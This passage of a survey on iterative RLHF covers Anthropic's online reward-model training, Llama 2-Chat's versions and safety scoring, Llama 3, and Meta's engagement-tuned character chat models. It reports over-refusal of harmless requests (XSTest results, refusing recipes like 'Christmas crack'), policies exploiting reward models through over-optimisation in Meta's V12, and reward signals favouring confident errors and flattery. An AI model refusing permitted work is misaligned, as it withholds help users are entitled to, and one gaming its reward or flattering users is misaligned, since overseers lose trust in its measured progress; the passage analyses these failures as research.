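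The figure of 150,000 applies only to this setup, in which each reward model had half the data and the team limited answers to 32 tokens, about a sentence or two. The test can also miss errors, because both reward models learned from the same raters. If those raters liked confident mistakes, both models would reward them and the scores would still agree. When the scores diverge, something has gone wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that the policy is improving.

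For much of training in the same runs, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. The team's explanation is that for a small change to the policy of size δ, the reward grows in proportion to δ while the divergence grows in proportion to δ².

Bai and colleagues guessed that this line might be an upper limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a limit of this form:

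average gain in reward ≤ √(2σ² × KL).

The limit holds if very high and very low scores are at most about as common among the starting policy's answers as in a normal distribution with variance σ². With σ = 1, a divergence of 2 allows a gain of at most 2 points, and a divergence of 8 allows at most 4. The limit applies to whatever reward the policy is maximising, so it does not show whether raters would agree that the answers had improved.

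### Retraining on the newest answers

A reward model may be unreliable on high-scoring answers if it has seen too few of them. One remedy is to collect more, and the best available policy is a good source because it has been trained to produce them. About once a week, Anthropic had raters compare answers from its newest policies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and used the combined data to train a new reward model and a new policy. Bai and colleagues call this "online" training, although they trained new models each time instead of continuously updating one.

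RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, which could leave each new batch of data too narrow. So the team gave raters several versions at once, from different weeks and different points in training. This also let the team compare the versions directly.

Later work supports the reasoning. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that learning the best policy from a fixed dataset requires examples from the whole range of possible answers, which is impractical because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. In simulations by Wolf and colleagues, which used a larger model in place of human raters, over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds but did not disappear, and most methods gained little after the third round.

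Anthropic's last reward model, trained on all the data, predicted raters' choices in 74% of held-out comparisons from the base set, 70% from the rejection-sampling set and 67% from the online set. The same model produced all three figures, so the fall reflects differences between the sets. The reward model scored the answers higher in each successive set, and the team took its falling accuracy as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. That makes further progress harder, because the reward model is less accurate on the kind of answer the policy now produces. The online set was also the smallest, so the reward model had fewer comparisons of this kind to learn from.

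### The controlled experiment

Raters clearly preferred the online models to earlier ones trained only on the base and rejection-sampling data. But the comparison favoured the online models, which had about 20% more data, better training settings and a reward model that could process longer conversations.

The team therefore ran a fairer test with two 52-billion-parameter policies. The first used a reward model trained on the base set's roughly 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. The second used a reward model trained on a mix of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the base, rejection-sampling and online sets. All other settings were the same. Raters compared versions from various points in the two runs and clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mix.

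Both runs used the same amount of data and the same settings, so the better result must come from the data itself, apart from chance differences between the runs. The experiment supports the claim that comparisons of better answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons of the original model's answers. This is slightly weaker than Bai and colleagues' conclusion that online training works. Two thirds of the mix was new, and half of that came from rejection sampling, which needs no weekly retraining. A third run with only base and rejection-sampling data would have shown how much the online comparisons added.

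The team warns that the raters probably also got better during the project, which would make the later comparisons better regardless of which model wrote the answers. During the online phase, some raters could rewrite an answer, and the team stored the rewritten version as preferred to the original. This affected less than 10% of the online data.

Both policies in the experiment were trained only for helpfulness, and the online phase collected no red-teaming comparisons. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that weekly retraining makes a model safer or reduces false refusals.

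### When raters and the reward model disagreed

The team also had raters compare versions from different stages of the final training runs, and converted the results to Elo scores. A difference of 1 in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The raters' comparisons showed that the assistant improved during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted.

Much of the difference between the reward model's estimate of the improvement and the raters' came from the conversations they judged. During training, the policy wrote only the final reply in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the raters' tests the versions under comparison wrote every reply. When the team ran the same reward model on those test conversations, its estimate fell considerably, though it was still higher than the raters'. The training scores had therefore exaggerated how much better the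 assistant would be in use.

Adding up gaps may also have inflated the predictions. If version C beats B by 2 points and B beats A by 2, addition puts C 4 points ahead of A. A 2-point lead means an 88% chance of being preferred, and a 4-point lead means 98%, which is probably too high for C over A. The team checked for this by counting only which answer the reward model preferred, not by how much, and got much the same result. Errors by the reward model therefore probably caused much of the remaining difference.

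Anthropic also hired professional writers to produce ideal replies, and raters preferred the final assistant's answer to the writer's 56% of the time. The reward model also tended to score the assistant higher, but the team thought this might be largely because the assistant had overfitted to the reward model. They cautioned against reading much into the raters' preference too, because many of the prompts were "softball questions".

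### Mistakes that raters did not catch

New comparisons can correct a reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer, but not the raters' own mistakes. Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest answers. They still often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have checked by clicking.

The reward models had a related weakness on a separate test written by people. In the three errors they made with most confidence, they preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the reward models strongly preferred a fluent account with the wrong number of electors to an admission of ignorance and a suggestion to use Google. The unfamiliar style of the human-written answers may have added to the problem, since the training data contained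 only answers written by models.

In another example, the final assistant explained the origin of the word "gaol" with small mistakes that the researchers thought most readers would miss without a reference book. Raters would not penalise such mistakes, so RLHF would not remove them. RLHF raised the large models' scores on TruthfulQA, but Bai and colleagues expected other methods to work better for honesty.

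## Llama 2-Chat, 2023: five versions and separate safety scoring

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a chat assistant whose parameters anyone could download, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The released models were the last of five numbered RLHF versions. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team made them, and is the fullest public account of successive versions of a general assistant. Meta replaced the models in 2024 with Llama 3, which is now old too.

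Meta followed the weekly schedule that Anthropic had tested the year before, but used far more data and two reward models instead of one. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that neither company fully released its data and training details.

### 1.4 million comparisons

Meta began with supervised fine-tuning and stopped collecting example answers after 27,540. The team checked 180 of the raters' answers against the model's own and found that the model's were often just as good, so the team shifted its effort to collecting preference comparisons.

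For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt, saw answers from two variants of the model, picked one, and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Helpfulness and safety were separate tasks with separate guidelines. In the safety task, raters wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers and then chose the safer answer, whereas Anthropic's raters had chosen the more harmful one. They also marked whether each answer was safe. Both answers were safe in 47% of the safety pairs, and only the chosen one was safe in 18%. In the other 35%, both were unsafe, so the preferred answer was only the less unsafe of the two.

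The team collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, and the last four made up more than half the total. The team also added about 1.5 million public comparisons, including Anthropic's. Raters started with simple prompts and moved on to harder ones. As the models improved, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose steeply, which fits Anthropic's observation that better answers are harder to rank.

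### A margin for clear preferences

The usual reward-model loss ignores how strongly a rater preferred an answer. Meta used the four-point ratings to add a margin m:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

The team tried two sets of margins. The smaller set ran from 1 for "significantly better" through 2/3 and 1/3 to 0 for "negligibly better", and the larger set used 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the chosen answer scores 1.0 more than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 without a margin, 0.69 with a margin of 1 and 2.13 with a margin of 3. Training therefore keeps pushing the two scores apart when the rater saw a large difference.

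On held-out helpfulness pairs, the margin raised accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% without it to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. For pairs rated "significantly better", accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.4% and 80.7%, but the large margin slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. The margin also pushed scores towards the extremes, and Touvron and colleagues warn that PPO can be sensitive to such changes. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores translates directly into the probability that a rater will choose one answer, but with a margin it no longer does.

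### Two reward models

Anthropic had found that a reward model trained on one kind of comparison did badly on the other, and had responded by mixing the data. Meta instead trained two models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A single model would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as better answers from worse ones, and the team expected two separate models to have an easier task. Meta still trained each model on some of the other's data. For example, the safety model's training mix included 10% helpfulness data, which helped it rank pairs in which both answers were safe.

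| Held-out pairs | Helpfulness model's accuracy | Safety model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety | 62.8% | 64.5% |

Each model did better on its own subject, though on safety the difference was under two points. The table compares two specialized models, so it does not show how a single model trained evenly on both kinds of data would have done.

The averages are low because many pairs were close. The safety model was right on 94.3% of safety pairs in which one response was rated "significantly better", compared with 55.3% of those in which one was rated "negligibly better". Touvron and colleagues argue that the clear cases matter most for improving the chat model.

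The safety model also learned from the raters' safe and unsafe labels, through an extra term in its loss. At a cut-off score of 0.5, this term raised the share of unsafe answers the model identified from 73.0% to 90.4%.

### Which score counts

During PPO each answer needed one reward, so Meta needed a rule for choosing between the two scores. Both run from 0 to 1 here:

- use the safety score if the prompt carries a tag marking it as likely to draw out an unsafe answer, or if the safety score is below 0.15;
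- otherwise use the helpfulness score.

Touvron and colleagues give both scores for a number of answers. Applying the rule to three of them shows how much depends on the tag:

| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score used if the prompt is tagged | Score used if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how a Ponzi scheme works and how its organisers set it up | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
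| Refuses to help sell customers cars that don't run | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Supplies insulting jokes for a comedy roast | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The Ponzi explanation receives a very high reward when the prompt is untagged and a low one when it is tagged. The jokes score below 0.15 for safety, so their helpfulness doesn't affect their reward, with or without the tag.

The chosen score then goes through two more steps. The team reversed the function σ, which turns 0.98 into about 3.9 and 0.21 into about −1.3, and put the results on a standard scale. This kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty, whose weight λ was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter ones. (Meta trained a 34-billion-parameter model but held it back because it had not had time to red-team it enough.)

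On the safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but this cut-off caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The 0.5 cut-off caught far more, but would probably also have flagged more safe answers. Tagging risky prompts was therefore important, because many unsafe answers to untagged prompts would have been rewarded for their helpfulness.

The rule can also reward unhelpful answers to harmless prompts, because the reward for a tagged prompt ignores helpfulness. One test prompt asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. A version trained on all the safety data replied that sexual activity with a pan was neither appropriate nor safe. The reply scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. If a prompt like this were tagged, PPO would reinforce that reply.

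### From V1 to V5

Meta trained RLHF-V1 to V4 by rejection sampling alone. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated the candidate answers, and the smaller models learned from the ones the reward model selected. For V5, Meta used rejection sampling and then ran PPO on the resulting model. Many developers adopted rejection sampling, and *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) lists Llama 3, Qwen2 and Apple Intelligence among the later systems that used it.

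Up to V3, each version learned only from answers sampled from the version before it. V3 was better overall but worse at some things, such as writing lines that rhyme. The team noticed this by reading the outputs, while the average reward was still rising. Each new version started again from the base model, so it was unlikely to learn skills that were rare among the previous version's selected answers. From V4, the team added the best answers from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but they give no figures.

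Another fault in the early versions was forgetting instructions. Told at the start of a conversation to act as a particular person, the model would drop the role after a few turns. After V3 Meta introduced a method it called Ghost Attention:

1. Attach the instruction to every user message in a sample conversation.
2. Have the latest model write an answer.
3. Delete the instruction from every message except the first.
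4. Fine-tune the model on the final answer only.

In a test on assigned hobbies and public figures, the model without this training followed the instruction in 10% of cases by the fourth turn and in none by the sixth. The model with the training followed it every time, up to the twentieth turn. This clear improvement between versions did not come from preference feedback, since the training did not require anyone to compare answers.

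### Checking the reward models against people

At each stage the team used its latest reward models to choose among candidate models. By this measure, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. But the same reward models had selected its training answers, so the team made several checks:

- Three raters scored answers on a seven-point scale. Average reward-model scores rose with the raters' scores.
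- A more general reward model, trained on public comparisons, showed no sign that the main models' scores were drifting away from human preferences. This test was only partly independent, because the main models had also learned from public comparisons.
- GPT-4 compared the answers with ChatGPT's. It favoured Llama 2-Chat by less than Meta's own reward models did, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.
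- The old and new versions both supplied answers for the next batch of comparisons, so raters compared them directly.

Human raters judged the final model less favorably. On about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each, the 70-billion-parameter model beat ChatGPT 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks. Both models received the same system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. When the team removed it from ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose to 44%, an increase of 8 percentage points, compared with its original lead of 3.5 points.

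These human results compare finished models with competitors. The published win rates between successive versions come from the reward models and GPT-4. Red teaming provides some human evidence across versions. Over several rounds, the number of prompts that drew a violation from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. Each new candidate also fixed, on average, about 90% of the violations found in the previous exercise. The team had trained on data from these exercises, so the 90% figure partly measures how well the models learned known cases.

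A model can also get a low violation rate by giving short replies. In Meta's human safety test, which used about 2,000 adversarial prompts, the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and Falcon, another open model, had similar violation rates. Falcon usually replied in a sentence or two, and raters gave it a much lower average score on a scale that also took helpfulness into account.

### What more safety data did

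Data, prompts, reward models and methods all changed between V1 and V5, so comparing their scores cannot identify what caused an improvement. One experiment varied only the amount of safety data. The team trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples.

As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose considerably and the lowest-scoring answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

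The model's answers to a request for comedy-roast jokes changed as the share of safety data increased. With 1% of the safety data, the model wrote the jokes and asked the user not to hurt anyone with them. With 25%, it declined, then offered a few milder ones. With 50% or more, it gave no jokes and recommended self-deprecating humour. The helpfulness score for this prompt fell from 0.65 at 1% to 0.38 at 100%.

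The team then counted false refusals, using a classifier trained to detect refusals. As the amount of safety data increased, the false refusal rate on the ordinary helpfulness test prompts rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one to eight in roughly 16,000 prompts. On 210 borderline prompts, which looked dangerous but were harmless, it rose from 15% to 27%. The model refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, because crack is an illegal drug. It also refused to explain how to make a "bomb drink" for a party.

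Eight refusals in 16,000 answers are too few to noticeably change the average helpfulness score, so it could have stayed steady even if the model became less helpful on borderline questions. The paper concedes that in some cases "our safety tuning goes too far".

Meta also used context distillation, with an instruction to be safe and responsible in place of Anthropic's example conversations. This led to more false refusals on ordinary prompts, so Meta used it only for adversarial ones. Even there it sometimes made good answers vague. The team therefore kept the answer written with the instruction only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

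### An outside test of false refusals

XSTest, the test that Chehbouni's team ran on models trained with Anthropic's data, has 250 harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds or build a weapon in Minecraft. It also has 200 dangerous questions, made by slightly changing harmless ones, to catch models that answer everything. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues read every answer themselves and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model both refuses and answers.

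| Model | Harmless: fully refused | Harmless: partly refused | Dangerous: fully refused | Dangerous: partly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2-Chat fully or partly refused almost 60% of the harmless questions. It fully refused 24 of the 25 that used violent words in a harmless setting, including one about killing someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. Asked about killing time at an airport, it first declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. GPT-4 refused far fewer of the harmless questions and was almost as strict on the dangerous ones, so safety did not require such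 a high refusal rate.

Removing the system prompt cut full refusals of harmless questions by almost two thirds, and the model still did not fully comply with any dangerous question. The prompt had told the model to avoid "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". Meta dropped it as the default after Röttger's team published their early results and others made similar complaints. Users of the default settings therefore got a less restrictive assistant without a new version of the model.

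The remaining false refusals probably come from training. Röttger and colleagues suggest that words such as "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in the safety data, so the model learned to react to the word instead of the meaning. They could not check this because Meta had not published the data. But Meta told its safety raters to write prompts that would provoke unsafe answers, which would produce that pattern.

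XSTest's questions are short, in English and chosen to cause mistakes, and some, such as a request for James Bond's social security number, are unlikely in practice. Its percentages therefore don't estimate how often users met a refusal. Meta's false-refusal rates of 0.05% on ordinary prompts and 27% on borderline ones show how much the choice of questions matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined how the structure of safety-training answers could reduce false refusals.

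### What Meta changed for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training for the next generation, including Llama 3.1, which later became the basis of Meta's social chat models. In each round, Meta collected new comparisons, used a reward model to select answers for supervised fine-tuning, and then applied DPO. Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO took less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests of how well a model follows precise instructions.

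Meta trained the reward model on comparisons from every round but used mainly the latest batches for DPO, since their answers were closest to what the current model would write. It dropped the margin because it helped less and less as the data grew. Meta kept only pairs in which raters had marked the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". Raters could also improve the chosen answer, so some prompts had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

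Meta added the ordinary imitation loss on the chosen answers, with a weight of 0.2, to keep DPO from making them less probable. It also left formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a message, out of the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and rejected answers, so training was pushing their probability up and down at once. Meta suspected that this conflict caused some models to repeat themselves or stop abruptly.

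For safety, Meta now trained on borderline prompts as well as adversarial ones, both in supervised fine-tuning and in DPO. This addresses the gap that Röttger and colleagues had suspected, because the training data now also includes alarming words in requests the model should answer. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach similar safety, and larger models were better at distinguishing borderline prompts from adversarial ones. Meta also limited how many training answers contained stock phrases such as "I apologize".

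Meta tested the results on its own benchmarks, with more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. The 405-billion-parameter model broke the safety rules much less often than a competing open model but had a higher rate of false refusals. Meta did not name the competitors or release the benchmarks, so outsiders cannot reproduce the comparison.

Meta also offered Llama Guard 3, a separate model that can screen users' requests, the assistant's answers, or both. On English prompts it changed the 405-billion-parameter model's rates as follows:

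| What Llama Guard 3 screened | Change in violations | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | −76% | +95% |
| Answers | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

Screening answers alone prevented almost as many violations as screening requests, while increasing false refusals by about a quarter as much. One likely reason is that an answer shows how the assistant interpreted an ambiguous request, which a filter can't determine from the request alone. Screening both requests and answers doubled the false refusals, with no change to the chat model.

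## Meta's social chat models, 2024 to 2025: fifteen versions tested on users

Meta also used Llama 3.1 to build AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Users create a character by writing its name, traits and instructions, and can share it with others. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the underlying model that Meta trained between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta wanted to increase engagement, meaning both how many people chatted with the characters and how much they chatted. It also checked safety and general ability, but did not try to maximise either.

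The project is unusual because Meta tested the versions on users, whereas Llama 2-Chat's published win rates between versions came from reward models and GPT-4. Meta ran small user trials of V2, V3 and V4, launched the characters to the public on 29 July 2024, and then A/B tested each version from V8 to V15, giving randomly chosen users the new version while others kept the current one.

### How Meta measured engagement

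Each A/B test ran for seven days, usually with 10% of traffic on each version. Meta compared two averages:

- Breadth is the share of periods in which a user engaged, averaged over everyone in the group. If the periods are days, someone who chats on two days out of seven counts as 0.29.
- Depth is the group's total engagement divided by the number of users who engaged at all.

Nie and colleagues do not define engagement exactly, though in their notes on the statistics they mention the number of messages a user sends. They report each result as a "lift", the percentage by which the new version's average exceeds the current version's.

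Depth can mislead because it leaves out people who never engaged. Suppose 50 users send 20 messages each in a week and another 50 send 4 each, so depth is 12. If a new version drives away all the light users, depth rises to 20 even though nobody is writing more. Breadth would fall, so the two numbers should be read together. Neither measures whether the conversations helped users.

### One cycle of training

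Each version went through roughly the same steps:

1. Meta sampled conversations from recent traffic, removed those that failed privacy or safety checks, and discarded near-duplicates. No character could supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% had to be opening exchanges.
2. Raters read the character's description and the conversation so far, then picked the more engaging of two replies. Some judged recorded conversations, which Meta calls static chats. Others talked to the character themselves, in interactive chats. Raters also flagged false refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies.
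3. Meta added the new preference pairs to the old ones and retrained its reward models.
4. For rejection sampling, Meta kept the highest-scoring reply to each user prompt only if it passed a minimum score. Some of the candidates came from a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained alongside but never deployed.
5. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the selected replies, mixed with safety data and general training data. A small round of DPO followed, mostly for urgent fixes to safety and style.
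6. In reinforcement learning, the policy wrote only the last reply of a recorded conversation.
7. The candidates went through automated tests and red teaming, and the best one went into an A/B test.

Meta trained two kinds of reward model. The pointwise model, the usual kind, scores each reply separately and supplied the reward in training. The pairwise model reads two replies together and predicts which one is preferred. Meta used both to compare versions of the chat model, hoping to detect with one reward model when a version had learned to exploit the other. Both reward models were trained on the same kind of data, so they could make the same mistakes.

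The team filtered out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, to keep the reward models from learning only that raters like long or emoji-filled replies. Replies averaged 52 tokens in V1 and 45 in V15, whereas in several earlier cases they had grown longer.

The team also had to choose prompts for extra training. It first picked those where the policy's replies had a low average score. This selected romantic and other role-play about four times too often, because long conversations consistently scored lower. The Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores for replies to the same prompt, so a low average may come from the prompt rather than from bad replies. The team switched to prompts where scores varied widely across several replies, since this meant the policy sometimes did much better than at other times.

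### Why user signals only helped select data

Users also left plenty of feedback, which Meta used to train small models to predict five signals: whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, a thumbs up or a thumbs down, or write a comment. The predictions for continuing and for a thumbs up agreed well with the main reward model about which versions were better.

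Users' thumbs up and thumbs down still made poor training rewards. Nie and colleagues found that users often saved their thumbs up for the final answer, even when a clarifying question had been useful, so the model learned to prefer wordy answers over asking questions. Many thumbs came at the end of a chat, next to thanks and good wishes, which taught the model to favour flattery, a problem OpenAI also had with ChatGPT. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a model could predict the reaction without judging the reply. Users who were already happy were also likely to react well to whatever came next.

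Meta therefore used the two better signals only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies for rejection sampling. The policy still learned from the replies these scores helped select, but reinforcement learning could no longer train it to exploit the signals. Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of V12 as a reason for this choice. That suggests V12 may have been trained directly on user signals, although they do not say so.

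### How quickly the reward models aged

The team tested four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons, dated from September to December 2024. Each model had learned from all the data up to the date in the first column. These are the accuracies on static chats:

| Training data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
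| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy fell from 72.5% on its own batch to 57.2% on the next one, less than a month later. Retraining with the October data raised accuracy on the October batch to 72.1%, with little loss on September's. On interactive chats, the September model scored 60.8% on its own batch and 50.3%, about chance, on the next. Retraining raised the second score to 64.4%.

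These drops are much steeper than any Anthropic or Meta had published for earlier assistants. A newer version wrote many of the replies in each later batch, but the users, their characters and the product were also changing, and the experiment does not separate these causes. Changed instructions are an unlikely explanation, because Nie and colleagues kept the rating guidelines nearly constant. They conclude that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences, which would also explain why later data barely improved accuracy on the older batches. Another possible explanation for the drops is that a model has an advantage on its own batch because some test pairs come from conversations similar to those in its training data. Its accuracy there would then overstate how well it had learned the raters' preferences.

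A separate experiment measured how much disagreement between raters obscured these results. Three raters judged each pair. When the test used one randomly chosen label per pair, pointwise models trained on these comparisons scored between 58.9% and 60.2%, against 59.0% for a baseline without the training, so the training seemed to have achieved almost nothing. On pairs where all three raters agreed, the trained models reached about 71%, against 67% for the baseline. Training on unanimous labels rather than single, noisy ones made almost no difference. A developer with a limited budget can therefore collect more pairs for training and reserve repeated ratings for the test set. Nie and colleagues caution that this may not hold where facts matter, because they studied only how engaging a reply was.

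### Prompts from the latest version

Recent data also improved the policy. The team ran reinforcement learning twice from the same starting model, once on prompts from the latest version's traffic and once on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the policy trained on the latest prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other. This is among the best evidence in the paper because the two runs differed only in their prompts.

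Each prompt here contains the conversation so far, including the character's own earlier replies, which a policy tends to imitate. The team found this when it tried to reduce emojis. It removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not raise a reply's score, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.20 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was copying emojis from the conversation history and adding more over time. Training on old traffic may likewise lead a new version to imitate older ones, which would explain part of the 10.6%.

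In a similar test of two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO gave 1.52% more breadth than online DPO, in which the policy generates new pairs as it trains.

### What the tests found

Before the launch, human raters compared each version with the one before. The newer version's win rate was between 50.2% and 52.5% with the raters, and between 53.6% and 57.6% with the reward model. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds across versions, the raters' choices imply that V7 would beat V2 in about 56% of comparisons, and the reward model's imply about 80%. The raters also compared the models with OpenAI's GPT-4o, against which the win rate rose from 38.5% for V2 to 46.2% for V7. That rise implies that V7 would beat V2 about 58% of the time, which is close to the lower estimate. As at Anthropic, the reward model correctly indicated that the versions were improving but greatly overstated the improvement.

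After the launch, the A/B tests took over from human win rates. The margins in this table are 95% confidence intervals, and the last two columns show how often the reward model preferred the new version's replies:

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
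| V10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, according to the detailed figures from Nie and colleagues, although they write that seven did. The exceptions were V8, which lost a little breadth, and V12, which lost depth. Only V10, V11, V13 and V14 improved both by more than the margin of error.

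Because users were assigned at random, the new version very likely caused these differences, but each version included changes besides preference training. V9 introduced image generation, which alone increased breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, as much as V9's whole gain. In V10, characters began to send pictures without being asked, which the team names as the main source of that version's gain. Some of the other gains may also have come from novelty, which a seven-day test cannot distinguish from a lasting change in habits. Total engagement rose throughout the period, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the model updates account for only part of the rise.

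### Version 12

Meta released V12 on 25 November 2024. On user traffic, the reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, the highest figure in the project. On internal traffic, the conversations of staff and contractors, it scored V12 higher only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth did not change.

The team diagnosed over-optimisation, concluding that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards replies that the reward model overrated because that model had overfitted to the user traffic in its training data. The ageing results are consistent with this. The newest reward model dated before V12's release, from 18 November, was right on only 61.9% of static pairs and 54.6% of interactive ones in the following batch.

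Nie and colleagues also blame an excess of emojis, which they say peaked in V11 and V12 and fell after they changed the rating guidelines and the data. But their version-by-version results don't show much of a peak. The share of replies with an emoji was 27.8% in V1, 15.9% in V11 and 16.7% in V12. Individual replies may have contained more emojis, which this measure wouldn't reflect.

Afterwards the team decided that a new version's reward-model win rate should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a large difference between the user and internal figures should count as a warning. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 kept to these rules, but V14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic. V14 also had the largest gain in breadth of any version, followed by V11, whose win rate was 66.5%. A strict limit of 65% would have stopped V11 and V14 as well as V12.

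The difference between the two traffic sources is a better warning sign in this data. It was 27 percentage points for V12 and at most 11 for any other version. But only one of the eight versions failed, so almost any rule drawn up afterwards will fit the data.

The win rate on user traffic also predicted the size of the gain poorly. Across all eight versions, its correlation with the change in depth is about 0.1, or 0.55 without V12. Meta learned that V12 was a step backwards only by testing it on users. The loss was small, with a confidence interval from −5.6% to −0.2%. If V12 was still in use when Meta tested V13, V13's gain of 19.4% may include some recovery from that loss.

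### False refusals

Raters flagged false refusals throughout the project. An AI grader then measured how often each version wrongly declined to give a normal answer, on internal conversations and, from V9, on user traffic:

| Traffic | V1 | V4 | V5 | V6 | V9 | V12 | V14 | V15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 19.6% | 17.0% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 19.8% | 15.5% | 13.0% | 14.6% |
| User | – | – | – | – | 48.8% | 26.5% | 14.9% | 20.4% |

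The paper's discussion gives different rates of wrong refusals: a peak above 30% in V5 and V6, about 20% on internal traffic by V15, and a fall on user traffic from over 20% to under 5%. The table's figures for internal traffic are probably right, because a fall from 19.6% to 14.6% matches the 25.5% relative improvement that the discussion also reports. There is no such check for user traffic, where V15's rate is about 20% in the table but under 5% in the discussion.

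In both accounts, false refusals jumped in V5 and fell later. Nie and colleagues attribute the jump to over-cautious safety tuning and the recovery to the feedback that followed. They describe the process as self-correcting, but no experiment isolated the cause. The internal rate did not return to V4's level until V10, which Meta released in late September, about three months after V5. The false refusal rate rose again on both kinds of traffic between V14 and V15.

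Even the lower rates are high compared with the 0.05% that Meta reported for Llama 2-Chat on ordinary prompts. The figures are not directly comparable, however, because these tests used curated conversations and a different judge.

### Faults that Meta could trace

The team found specific causes for several narrower problems. For example, when people wrote in Hindi, the characters often replied in English or added an unrequested translation. The reward model gave higher scores to English replies to Hindi prompts. Meta collected preference pairs to correct that bias and added fine-tuning and DPO data based on the failures. On a difficult test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unwanted translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%.

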